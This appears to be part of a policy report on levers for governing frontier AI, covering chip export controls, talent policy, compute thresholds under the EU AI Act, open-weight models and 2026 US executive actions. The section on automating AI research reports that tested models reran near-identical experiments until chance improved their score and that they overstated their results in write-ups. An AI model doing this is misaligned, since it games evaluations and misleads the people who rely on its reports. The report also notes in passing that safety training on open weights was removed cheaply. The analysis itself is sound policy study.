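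The drawbacks are easier to see. Chinese companies have said they want to buy millions of American chips, worth tens of billions of dollars. If Nvidia can't sell them, it loses money it could have spent on research, although it can sell many of the same chips elsewhere while they are scarce. Foreign goodwill is harder to recover. Singapore and Thailand are American security partners, but their companies now need licences that American competitors operating in the same country don't. Some may look for other suppliers. China can't offer much of an alternative while its own developers are short of chips, but that may change by 2030. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home. That conclusion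 fits the evidence best, and a delay has value if the United States uses the time to invest.

### A lead in chips and the safety of AI

All of this evidence is about how much compute each country has, which can easily change without making AI safer. A licence for a shipment of H200s depends on who will receive the chips and how powerful the chips are. It doesn't require anyone to test a model, secure its parameters or monitor its agents.

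A longer lead could give American companies room to slow down, as some advocates hope, and six extra months would be long enough for a good deal of testing. But an export rule can't make companies use the time that way. A company under pressure from three American competitors may use it to train a larger model, and nothing in the November rule would prevent that.

Controls could reduce danger more directly by keeping a harmful ability out of a rival's hands, but their record on this is mixed at best. Moonshot built Kimi K3 after almost four years of controls, and although the model trailed its American rivals at hacking, it completed one full simulated attack. Its weights are public, so a criminal who wants to use it can rent a few restricted chips commercially instead of buying them.

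## Researchers and engineers as a focus of policy

Many Chinese companies bought H800 chips while it was legal, but few trained a model that rivalled OpenAI's, as DeepSeek did. The case for focusing policy on people starts from differences like this and has three premises: few people can build a frontier model, much of what they know isn't written down, and they choose where to work. If these are true, a country can control its chips perfectly and still lose its lead when the people who know how to use them leave.

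The first premise looks sound. DeepSeek credited 148 people with research and engineering on V3, the model R1 was built on, and named only 18 core contributors to R1. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted 265 authors on OpenAI's safety document for o1.

The unwritten knowledge is partly what researchers call *taste*. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. In that study, the strongest human researchers first measured how much a score varied by chance from run to run, and later discarded any improvement smaller than that. This method is not secret, but a newcomer with the same chips might well not use it. Unwritten knowledge could explain the gaps in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues measured between developers,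 but so could better data.

Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, grants that China has world-class engineers but expects compute to decide the competition. This view and the view that people matter most could each be right about part of the problem, since a good researcher without chips can't test anything.

### Why people are harder to govern than chips

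Policy aimed at researchers and engineers does worse than policy aimed at chips on the first of the four tests, which is whether it reaches the activity that does the damage. A work visa determines which country an engineer lives in, but not what the engineer builds there or whether anyone tests it properly.

Engineers are also harder to measure than chips. Officials can count them, but can't look up an engineer's ability as they can a chip's processing performance. Citations are the usual proxy, but different citation measures can rank the same groups differently. The o1 document's authors averaged about four times as many citations as DeepSeek's, yet the typical DeepSeek author scored slightly higher on the *h-index*, which rewards a steady record of cited papers.

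People can also share knowledge without losing it, which isn't true of chips. A researcher who moves to a rival can teach fifty colleagues there, and the old team still knows everything it knew. A government that stops the next researcher from leaving can't recover the knowledge that has already spread.

Policy aimed at researchers and engineers compares worst with the alternatives in the burden it places on bystanders, because people have rights. In 2018 the US Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to the prosecution of several academics over undisclosed Chinese ties. A number of the cases collapsed, scientists of Chinese descent complained that they were being singled out, and the department ended the programme in 2022. Such suspicion can drive away people a government wants to keep.

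### Who stays and who still comes

The best-known count of AI talent was the Paulson Institute's tracker, which followed authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its last edition covered 2022. That year 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

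*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up 100 Chinese researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked at American organisations. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had gone back to China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this "honestly quite surprising", but it fits an older CSET study, which found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

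The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the second-to-last year of the data and 11 in the last, so roughly half of the decline came in one year. Part of that sudden drop may reflect delays in the data, since a move often becomes visible only when the researcher publishes from a new address. More researchers still enter the United States than leave it (Fortune, 2026). India had the largest net outflow of any country in the index, according to ThePrint.

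The United States is therefore keeping the researchers it has while attracting far fewer new ones. The Carnegie study couldn't have detected the drop in arrivals, because everyone in it had arrived by 2019. If arrivals stay this low, the effect on American laboratories will probably take years to show, as senior researchers retire or leave and fewer junior ones replace them.

All these counts rely on publications, and leading companies publish less than they did, so the people who matter most to frontier AI are becoming the hardest to count. Industry contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those from 2024. The American share of the top 100 fell from 64 to 46 between 2021 and 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41.

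### Where DeepSeek's authors came from

In a study for the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston examined the backgrounds of everyone credited on the first five papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They looked up each person's past employers and universities in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added two newer papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
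|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Careers entirely at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation, past or present | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

The row on careers spent entirely in China is the most important. DeepSeek came within months of the American leaders, and more than half of its known authors have no recorded study or work abroad. Because these people never applied for American visas, visa policy could not have kept them from joining DeepSeek.

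Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States trains researchers and then fails to keep them, since most of the authors with American experience are now in China. Their study can't support this because it began with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, and most such people would live in China anyway. It left out anyone who trained at Stanford and stayed in California. The Carnegie study is much better evidence on retention because it began with researchers in America. It found that 87% stayed.

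The OpenAlex records also contain errors, probably because many Chinese researchers share a name. They list DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and at Otsuka, a drug company. They show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although published biographies mention study and work only in China. Such errors add foreign posts to careers that had none, so the true share of authors trained entirely in China is probably higher than 54%. However, about a quarter of the people credited on V3 worked in data annotation, business or compliance, and their schooling is weak evidence about who can design a frontier model.

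### Instruments for getting ahead

Most policies aimed at AI researchers are meant to give a country or a company an advantage. Immigration policy is the main example. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, for an initial 12 months, on new petitions for the H-1B, the standard American work visa for specialists. The fee equals about five months' full-time pay at the $119 an hour that TasteVal paid its experts. A frontier laboratory can afford that, but a university or small start-up often can't. Guidance issued a month later exempted people already in the country who were switching from another visa, such as a student visa, so the fee mostly affects people hired directly from abroad. It came too late in the year to explain much of the decline in arrivals.

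Exceptional researchers can apply for the O-1 visa instead, which has no such fee and no annual cap. But officials judge applicants largely on prizes, publications and press coverage, so a brilliant engineer whose employer publishes nothing may have little to show them. Tighter limits on Chinese students could also speed up China's own training of talent and reduce American influence over it, according to the Hoover Institution.

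China has tried to attract researchers and to keep the ones it has. Its Thousand Talents Plan, begun in 2008, offered scientists abroad high salaries and their own laboratories if they came back, and in October 2025 China added a visa for young foreign scientists. In early 2025, newspapers reported that officials had told prominent AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek staff had handed over their passports. Beijing has published no such rule, so outsiders do not know how many people this affects. The two policies conflict, because a researcher in California has less reason to go home if they might not be allowed to leave again.

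Export law applies to people as well as goods. Under the *deemed export* rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence. Permanent residents and published research are exempt. The rule matters to chip designers but has had little effect at AI laboratories, because most training methods have never been on the control list.

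The October 2022 chip controls included a harsher measure, which required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Equipment companies withdrew American staff from those factories within days. No other policy aimed at people has had such a visible effect. It worked because the skilled staff were few, worked at known sites and were citizens or permanent residents whom Washington could regulate. Most of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers meet none of these conditions.

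*Non-compete* clauses forbid employees to join a rival for some time after leaving. California refuses to enforce them, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco laboratory and immediately join another, although taking documents would still be theft of trade secrets. By contrast, when Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, inventors there changed employers less often, especially those in narrow technical fields. The effect of non-competes on a country's lead in AI is ambiguous. California's rule lets methods leak between American companies, so the leading company loses its advantage, but the whole group probably becomes stronger. China allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays for them.

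### Instruments for safety

None of these measures makes AI safer by itself, because a government could attract every researcher it wants and those researchers could still rush to build something dangerous.

Whistleblower protection is the main safety policy aimed at researchers and engineers. Staff may know months before any official that a test was skipped or a model misbehaved, but they have strong reasons to keep quiet. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they did not sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the agreements became public.

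Since January 2026, a California law has barred frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job includes assessing or managing safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Other engineers who find a problem may have to rely on weaker, general protections. The law also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. EU whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool. A US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers more broadly and override confidentiality agreements that stop them from speaking up.

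It is hard to tell how well these measures work, because a confidential report that leads to a quiet fix leaves no public trace. But they are cheap, and unlike a compute threshold, they can reveal dangers that no legislator anticipated. They depend on someone inside noticing the problem and caring enough to report it.

Governments also need to employ a few of these people. At TasteVal's hourly rate, the US testing centre's entire $10 million budget would pay for about 42 full-time experts, leaving nothing for computers or rent. A fast route into public service for AI researchers might do more for safety than most visa reforms, though governments would have to compete with the salaries at the companies those researchers would be examining.

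### Can AI do the researchers' work?

The argument for focusing policy on researchers and engineers weakens if AI can do their work. Two tests published in October 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether it can.

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal from eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carries them out. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, gave them the same coding agent and time, and took the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. They then compared how much computing each side needed:

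multiplier = expert's chip-hours ÷ model's chip-hours, to reach the same score

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed about 17 hours to match what took the expert 40. The expert was the best of about three people on each problem, not one person who was the best of all 24. With only eight problems, the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above the human standard. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

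*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by Owen and Bye (2026) for Epoch AI, describes the other test, which required an actual discovery. Two models each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access, and they had to beat a strong existing training method. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gain, apparently by reusing older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look stronger than they were.

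The two tests used different models, which explains some of the contrast, but the tasks differ more. TasteVal supplies the problem and a quick, reliable score, and combining known techniques well is enough to win. Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 of the models' final submissions checked against the literature, and none contained a truly new component. None of the human submissions did either, so the test hardly calls for invention and doesn't show that people are more inventive. Epoch AI's test required the model to find its own direction, come up with something new and make it work.

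When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, as it often is in real research, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the score visible, so a fair comparison would be more favorable to the model. Four problems are also too few to be sure of the drop. Still, the result suggests that part of the models' advantage depends on having a clear target.

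Epoch AI's test also holds the models to a high standard: a technique good enough to publish, which was one success among an unknown number of human attempts. Most human researchers given the same 3,000 chip-hours would presumably have missed it too. The test also covers only one technique, and a different one might have given a different result.

Other evidence mostly supports the distinction between running experiments and having ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents working on the central questions of two unpublished papers did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the answers. None of Prime Intellect's model runs produced a fundamentally new method. The testing organisation METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon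 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

But progress can speed up a great deal without new ideas from AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

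If TasteVal is a fair guide, a company can now buy a large part of an experienced researcher's daily work at about a thirtieth of the price. A country with many chips could therefore make up for much of a shortage of researchers, and a country with many researchers but few chips would lose some of its advantage. That favours the United States over China, and it makes chips a more valuable focus for policy than before and ordinary research staff a less valuable one.

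Epoch AI's result implies that the few people who come up with new methods are still worth competing for. They may be more valuable than before, because AI can test their ideas faster. Companies also need people skilled enough to notice when a model has presented a failure as a success. Recruitment policy would then have to focus on a much smaller group, whom a visa office would struggle to identify.

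Automation could make whistleblower protection less effective sooner than it reduces the competition for talent. If a laboratory replaces most of its engineers with agents, it has fewer people who might notice a problem or whose resignation would slow the laboratory down.

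## Rules that attach to AI models

The argument for focusing policy on models has three premises. First, one model is used in thousands of products, so fixing the model can fix them all. Second, evaluators can find dangerous abilities before release. Third, the developer can fix a fault better than any customer can, because it chose the training data and can retrain the model. Officials can also test a model no matter who built it, even at a laboratory with few engineers left to report a problem.

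All three claims are partly true. A flaw in a popular model such as Alibaba's Qwen spreads to the many models derived from it, but a repair spreads as easily only if the developer runs the model on its own servers. Tests can work well, as the hacking tests of Kimi K3 did, but they show only what the testers got the model to do. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, much of a system's ability now comes from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. As for repairs, a hospital can't retrain the chatbot it bought, but it decides what to use the chatbot for, and no developer can fix a bad decision about that.

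The head of Anthropic proposes the most far-reaching model rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues that frontier models should have to pass technical tests and audits, as aircraft do, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails. Anthropic would be among the companies tested, and it could afford the tests more easily than a small rival. The comparison with aircraft also depends on inspectors knowing what to test for. The aviation industry has had decades to agree on what makes a wing safe, but the European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that outside evaluators of AI may at first use inconsistent methods.

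### Where legislators drew the line

A rule about dangerous models needs a way to identify them before anyone has tested them, and legislators have mostly used training compute. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP.

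President Biden's order of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers had to report training runs above it, share the results of their safety tests, and describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26, and later added the condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. Developers of covered models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that even the bill's customer checks for data centres depended on the threshold, since they applied only to customers who used enough compute to train a covered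 model.

The compute and cost thresholds in SB 1047 nearly coincided at first. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 57 million chip-hours, which comes to $114 million at $2 an hour, a plausible rental price for an H100 in 2024. At $1 an hour, the same run would have fallen below the cost threshold, so the bill would have covered fewer models as chips got cheaper. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

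The European and American compute thresholds are far enough apart that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B falls between them. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. That is nearly four times the European threshold but less than two fifths of the American one. The Commission tolerates a 30% error in such estimates, which makes no difference for this model but would for one at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

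### What the EU requires of a developer

The European rules have two layers. The lower one covers general-purpose models. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

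Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before they start. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks from then to notify the Commission. A developer can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to prove this and must comply with the rules in the meantime. It cannot rely on good safeguards to make this argument, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk rather than as evidence that there is none.

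The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *Article 52* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, allows the developer to ask for a reassessment after six months and requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. Developers that sign it write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. They must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they fulfil them.

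For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

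These cases will be hard for the European Commission because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. But the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, and says that risk duties continue throughout it. It also counts internal use as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

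Models released before 2 August 2025 have extra time and need not comply until 2 August 2027. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, will be three years old by then.

### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI searched developers' releases, leaderboards and download sites and found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025. It could not rule out 22 more. The later counts in the table are forecasts from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

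| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027 | No forecast | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | No forecast | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

If the number of models above the 10^25 threshold grew steadily between Kumar and Manning's two figures, it would reach about 65 in December 2026, more than the number of people in the AI Office's safety unit. That total is only a rough guide to the unit's workload, because the forecast includes models that nobody sells in Europe and leaves out little-known ones.

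The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 organisations, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Officials who get to know those three companies therefore know the developers of more than half the models on the list.

Some of the compute figures are little more than guesses. Epoch AI infers GPT-4.5's compute from its test scores as 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the figure Mertens and colleagues used. Both figures put GPT-4.5 above the European threshold, but only the higher one puts it above the American threshold. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage of compute that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it. The company that rented out the chips can do so, but researchers who have only the finished product evidently can't.

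### Ability that the threshold misses

A compute threshold makes most sense if training compute largely determines what a model can do. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that it doesn't, and that thresholds are "likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

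That comparison exaggerates the problem because it compares parameters rather than compute. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta's small Llama on about 15 trillion, so by the 6ND formula Falcon used about five times as much compute. But Hooker is right about the trend, and newer evidence is stronger than hers. Kimi K2.5 was trained with less compute than the European threshold, yet it matched Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used fifty times the threshold.

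Reasoning models widen the gap because they gain ability from inference compute. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably below even the EU threshold. Ansari found that none of the EU, US and British thresholds counted inference compute.

Inference compute can't replace training altogether. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a case in which performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute, but says a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of a 100,000-fold increase. Extra inference compute also adds to the cost of every answer. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, which costs roughly a tenth of a cent at the chip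 speed and price used above. Using ten thousand times as much compute would cost about $9. A company with millions of customers can't afford that for every answer, though it is affordable for someone who wants the answer to a single dangerous question.

Counting inference compute toward the threshold would make the rule depend on how customers use a model as well as on the model itself. The developer doesn't know in advance what that use will be, and if the weights are public it may never find out. Rules that require monitoring a system while it runs are better suited to covering inference.

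### What counts as training?

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that legislators will struggle to define training compute. Developers now train models partly on *synthetic data*, text that another model has written, and legislators would have to decide whether the compute used to produce it counts. They would also have to decide how to treat failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that these questions can be answered, but there are many possible answers, and two American states might choose different ones.

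Their paper came out on 7 July 2025, and eleven days later the Commission answered several of the questions. Compute used to generate synthetic data counts, including data the developer throws away, unless the data is public. Compute used for failed experiments doesn't count, nor does compute used to train a larger model that the developer then distils into a smaller one.

These answers are clear but can produce odd results. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens, and its developer uses them to train a model with 20 billion. Training the small model takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the text takes 1.6 × 10^24, so the total is well below the threshold. If the developer has the large model generate ten versions of everything and keeps the best, the total rises to 1.6 × 10^25 and the small model presumably has systemic risk. If the developer then publishes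 the text, the total falls back to 2.4 × 10^23 under the wording of the guidelines, although the model hasn't changed. Few companies would give away such valuable data to avoid the rules, but some might give away part of it.

Automated research will cause more trouble. The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory experiments. They don't specify whether this exclusion still applies when AI agents run the experiments and learn the lessons.

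Heim and Koessler would avoid most of this by counting only the main training run. They wrote in 2024, when later stages usually took about 1% of the compute. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry estimates of 10 to 20%, and many observers expected the share to grow. Leaving out the later stages would simplify the count, but reasoning models get much of their ability from them.

### A filter and what gets through it

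Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these criticisms of compute as a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy and want to use it only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve attention. Tests of what those models can do would then determine which safeguards they need. Pistillo and colleagues' *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), as Ansari summarises it, similarly regards thresholds as practical but calls for capability tests and monitoring after release as well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that thresholds for compute, capability and risk have different functions, so none can replace another.

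The defence is a good answer to the complaint that a fixed threshold will catch too many ordinary models, because a filter can raise some false alarms if they do little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about registration rules, where the worst outcome is that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. It argues for much more care with rules that restrict what a company may release. The EU's rules fall between these two kinds. Notification is paperwork, but above 10^25 FLOP a developer must also test the model and secure it against theft, which is expensive for a small company with an ordinary model.

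Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that changes as models grow, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. If Grok 4 were the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be covered.

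A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it releases models from scrutiny without making them safer. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after someone else trains a larger one. Kimi K2.5, which already falls below the fixed threshold, would fall even further below a moving one. A moving threshold suits a regulator who wants to monitor the most advanced models, but it does little for one who is worried about a particular capability.

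European law already combines fixed and relative standards. The 10^25 presumption is fixed, but the Commission doesn't read "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability, so the developer of a middling model can argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission can also change the threshold, though according to Ansari it was still 10^25 in September 2026.

The filter defence is much weaker when the filter misses a model it should have caught. A capability test can correct a false alarm, but nobody runs the test on a model that the filter missed. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is therefore more important than it appears. Kimi K2.5's benchmark results were public, and an official who read them would have had good reason to examine the model more closely. A filter that used either compute or published test results would have caught it, but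 such a filter would also give developers a reason to publish less flattering results.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the hardest case for rules that attach to models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can quickly add a safeguard or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither to copies that others have downloaded. The EU does not exempt open models with systemic risk from its duties, but the duty to keep reducing risk throughout a model's life is hard to fulfil after the weights are released. A Commission order to take the model off the market would not reach the downloaded copies either. In practice, the developer has to do all its risk reduction before release.

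Before release, developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training. In 2023 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI misuse, removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The EU treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or some $14 million of rented chips. The threshold sensibly exempts thousands of harmless projects, but it also exempts modifications like Palisade's.

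Removing dangerous material from the training data should protect a model for longer than refusal training, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data without texts that could help with biological weapons. The models knew much less about the subject, and further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text did not easily restore the knowledge. This is stronger protection than refusal training gives, but that much further training would take only about seven hours on a single H100, if compute is estimated as six times parameters times tokens. The models could also still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

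Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The removal doubled the model's failure rate but gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Since K3 was about three months old, this perhaps set Moonshot back a few weeks. Moonshot published the model's weights twelve days after announcing it.

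The result probably reflects the nature of hacking more than Moonshot's effort. Finding a security flaw in a program takes much the same skill as finding a bug, and a developer can't remove that skill without making the model worse at programming, which many customers want it for. Help with a biological weapon depends more on specialised facts, which are easier to leave out. Model-level care may therefore achieve a good deal in biology but rather little in cybersecurity. Removing more of the skill might have lowered the hacking score further, but a company that competes on coding has little reason to try.

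To stop such a release, a government would have to act before the weights were public, and in the United States its legal authority to do so is uncertain. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. One question is whether publishing weights is protected speech. An American appeals court held in 2000 that source code is, but that reasoning may not extend to weights, because people can't read a file of 400 billion numbers as they can source code. Vagle (2026) considers the question open in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* and would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

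*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain. They can't do much about model weights that have already been published. No American law on model releases binds Moonshot, which is in Beijing.

### Washington turns to models

For more than a year after revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration opposed rules for AI models. According to Mondaq, it changed course because of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

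On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. It invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks for this purpose (Ropes & Gray, 2026), and agencies had until 1 August to design the details (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The order expressly states that it gives no power to create a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement (Alston & Bird). In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), Olaizola Rosenblat argues that the order's main fault was that it contained the elements of a workable system but did not make it compulsory.

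Critics of compute thresholds had been asking for a measure of danger instead of a proxy, and benchmarks of hacking ability provide one. But the main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can work out in advance whether the rule applies to them, and they cannot do that if the benchmark is classified.

Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls, rather than the order itself, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, probably because a company that sells to anyone with a credit card can hardly check every user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

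OpenAI was next, before the end of June. Under pressure from the administration, it at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but thought cooperating was the best way to a wider release.

### Is this licensing?

Several observers quickly concluded that the supposedly voluntary programme was compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, sees GPT-5.6 as the deciding case. After 12 June, people wondered whether the administration was singling out Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military use of Claude, but the restrictions on OpenAI suggested a wider policy.

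J. Benton Heath, writing for Just Security, argues against this reading on legal grounds. He says a president can't create a licensing requirement without a statute, the order cites none that would allow it, and the courts would soon stop any attempt to enforce one. His argument is convincing about the order, but the administration already had an export control statute it could use against Anthropic, and officials could threaten to use it again. A developer that declines the voluntary review has to consider that possibility. Together, the order and the export law could work much like a licence requirement, even though the order alone does not.

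The export route also has a legal weakness. The Commerce Department had long held that renting out chips over a network was not an export. If that is right, it is not obvious why letting a foreigner query a model on an American server should be one. A court might have settled the matter, but the models were available again within 19 days, probably sooner than any court would have ruled.

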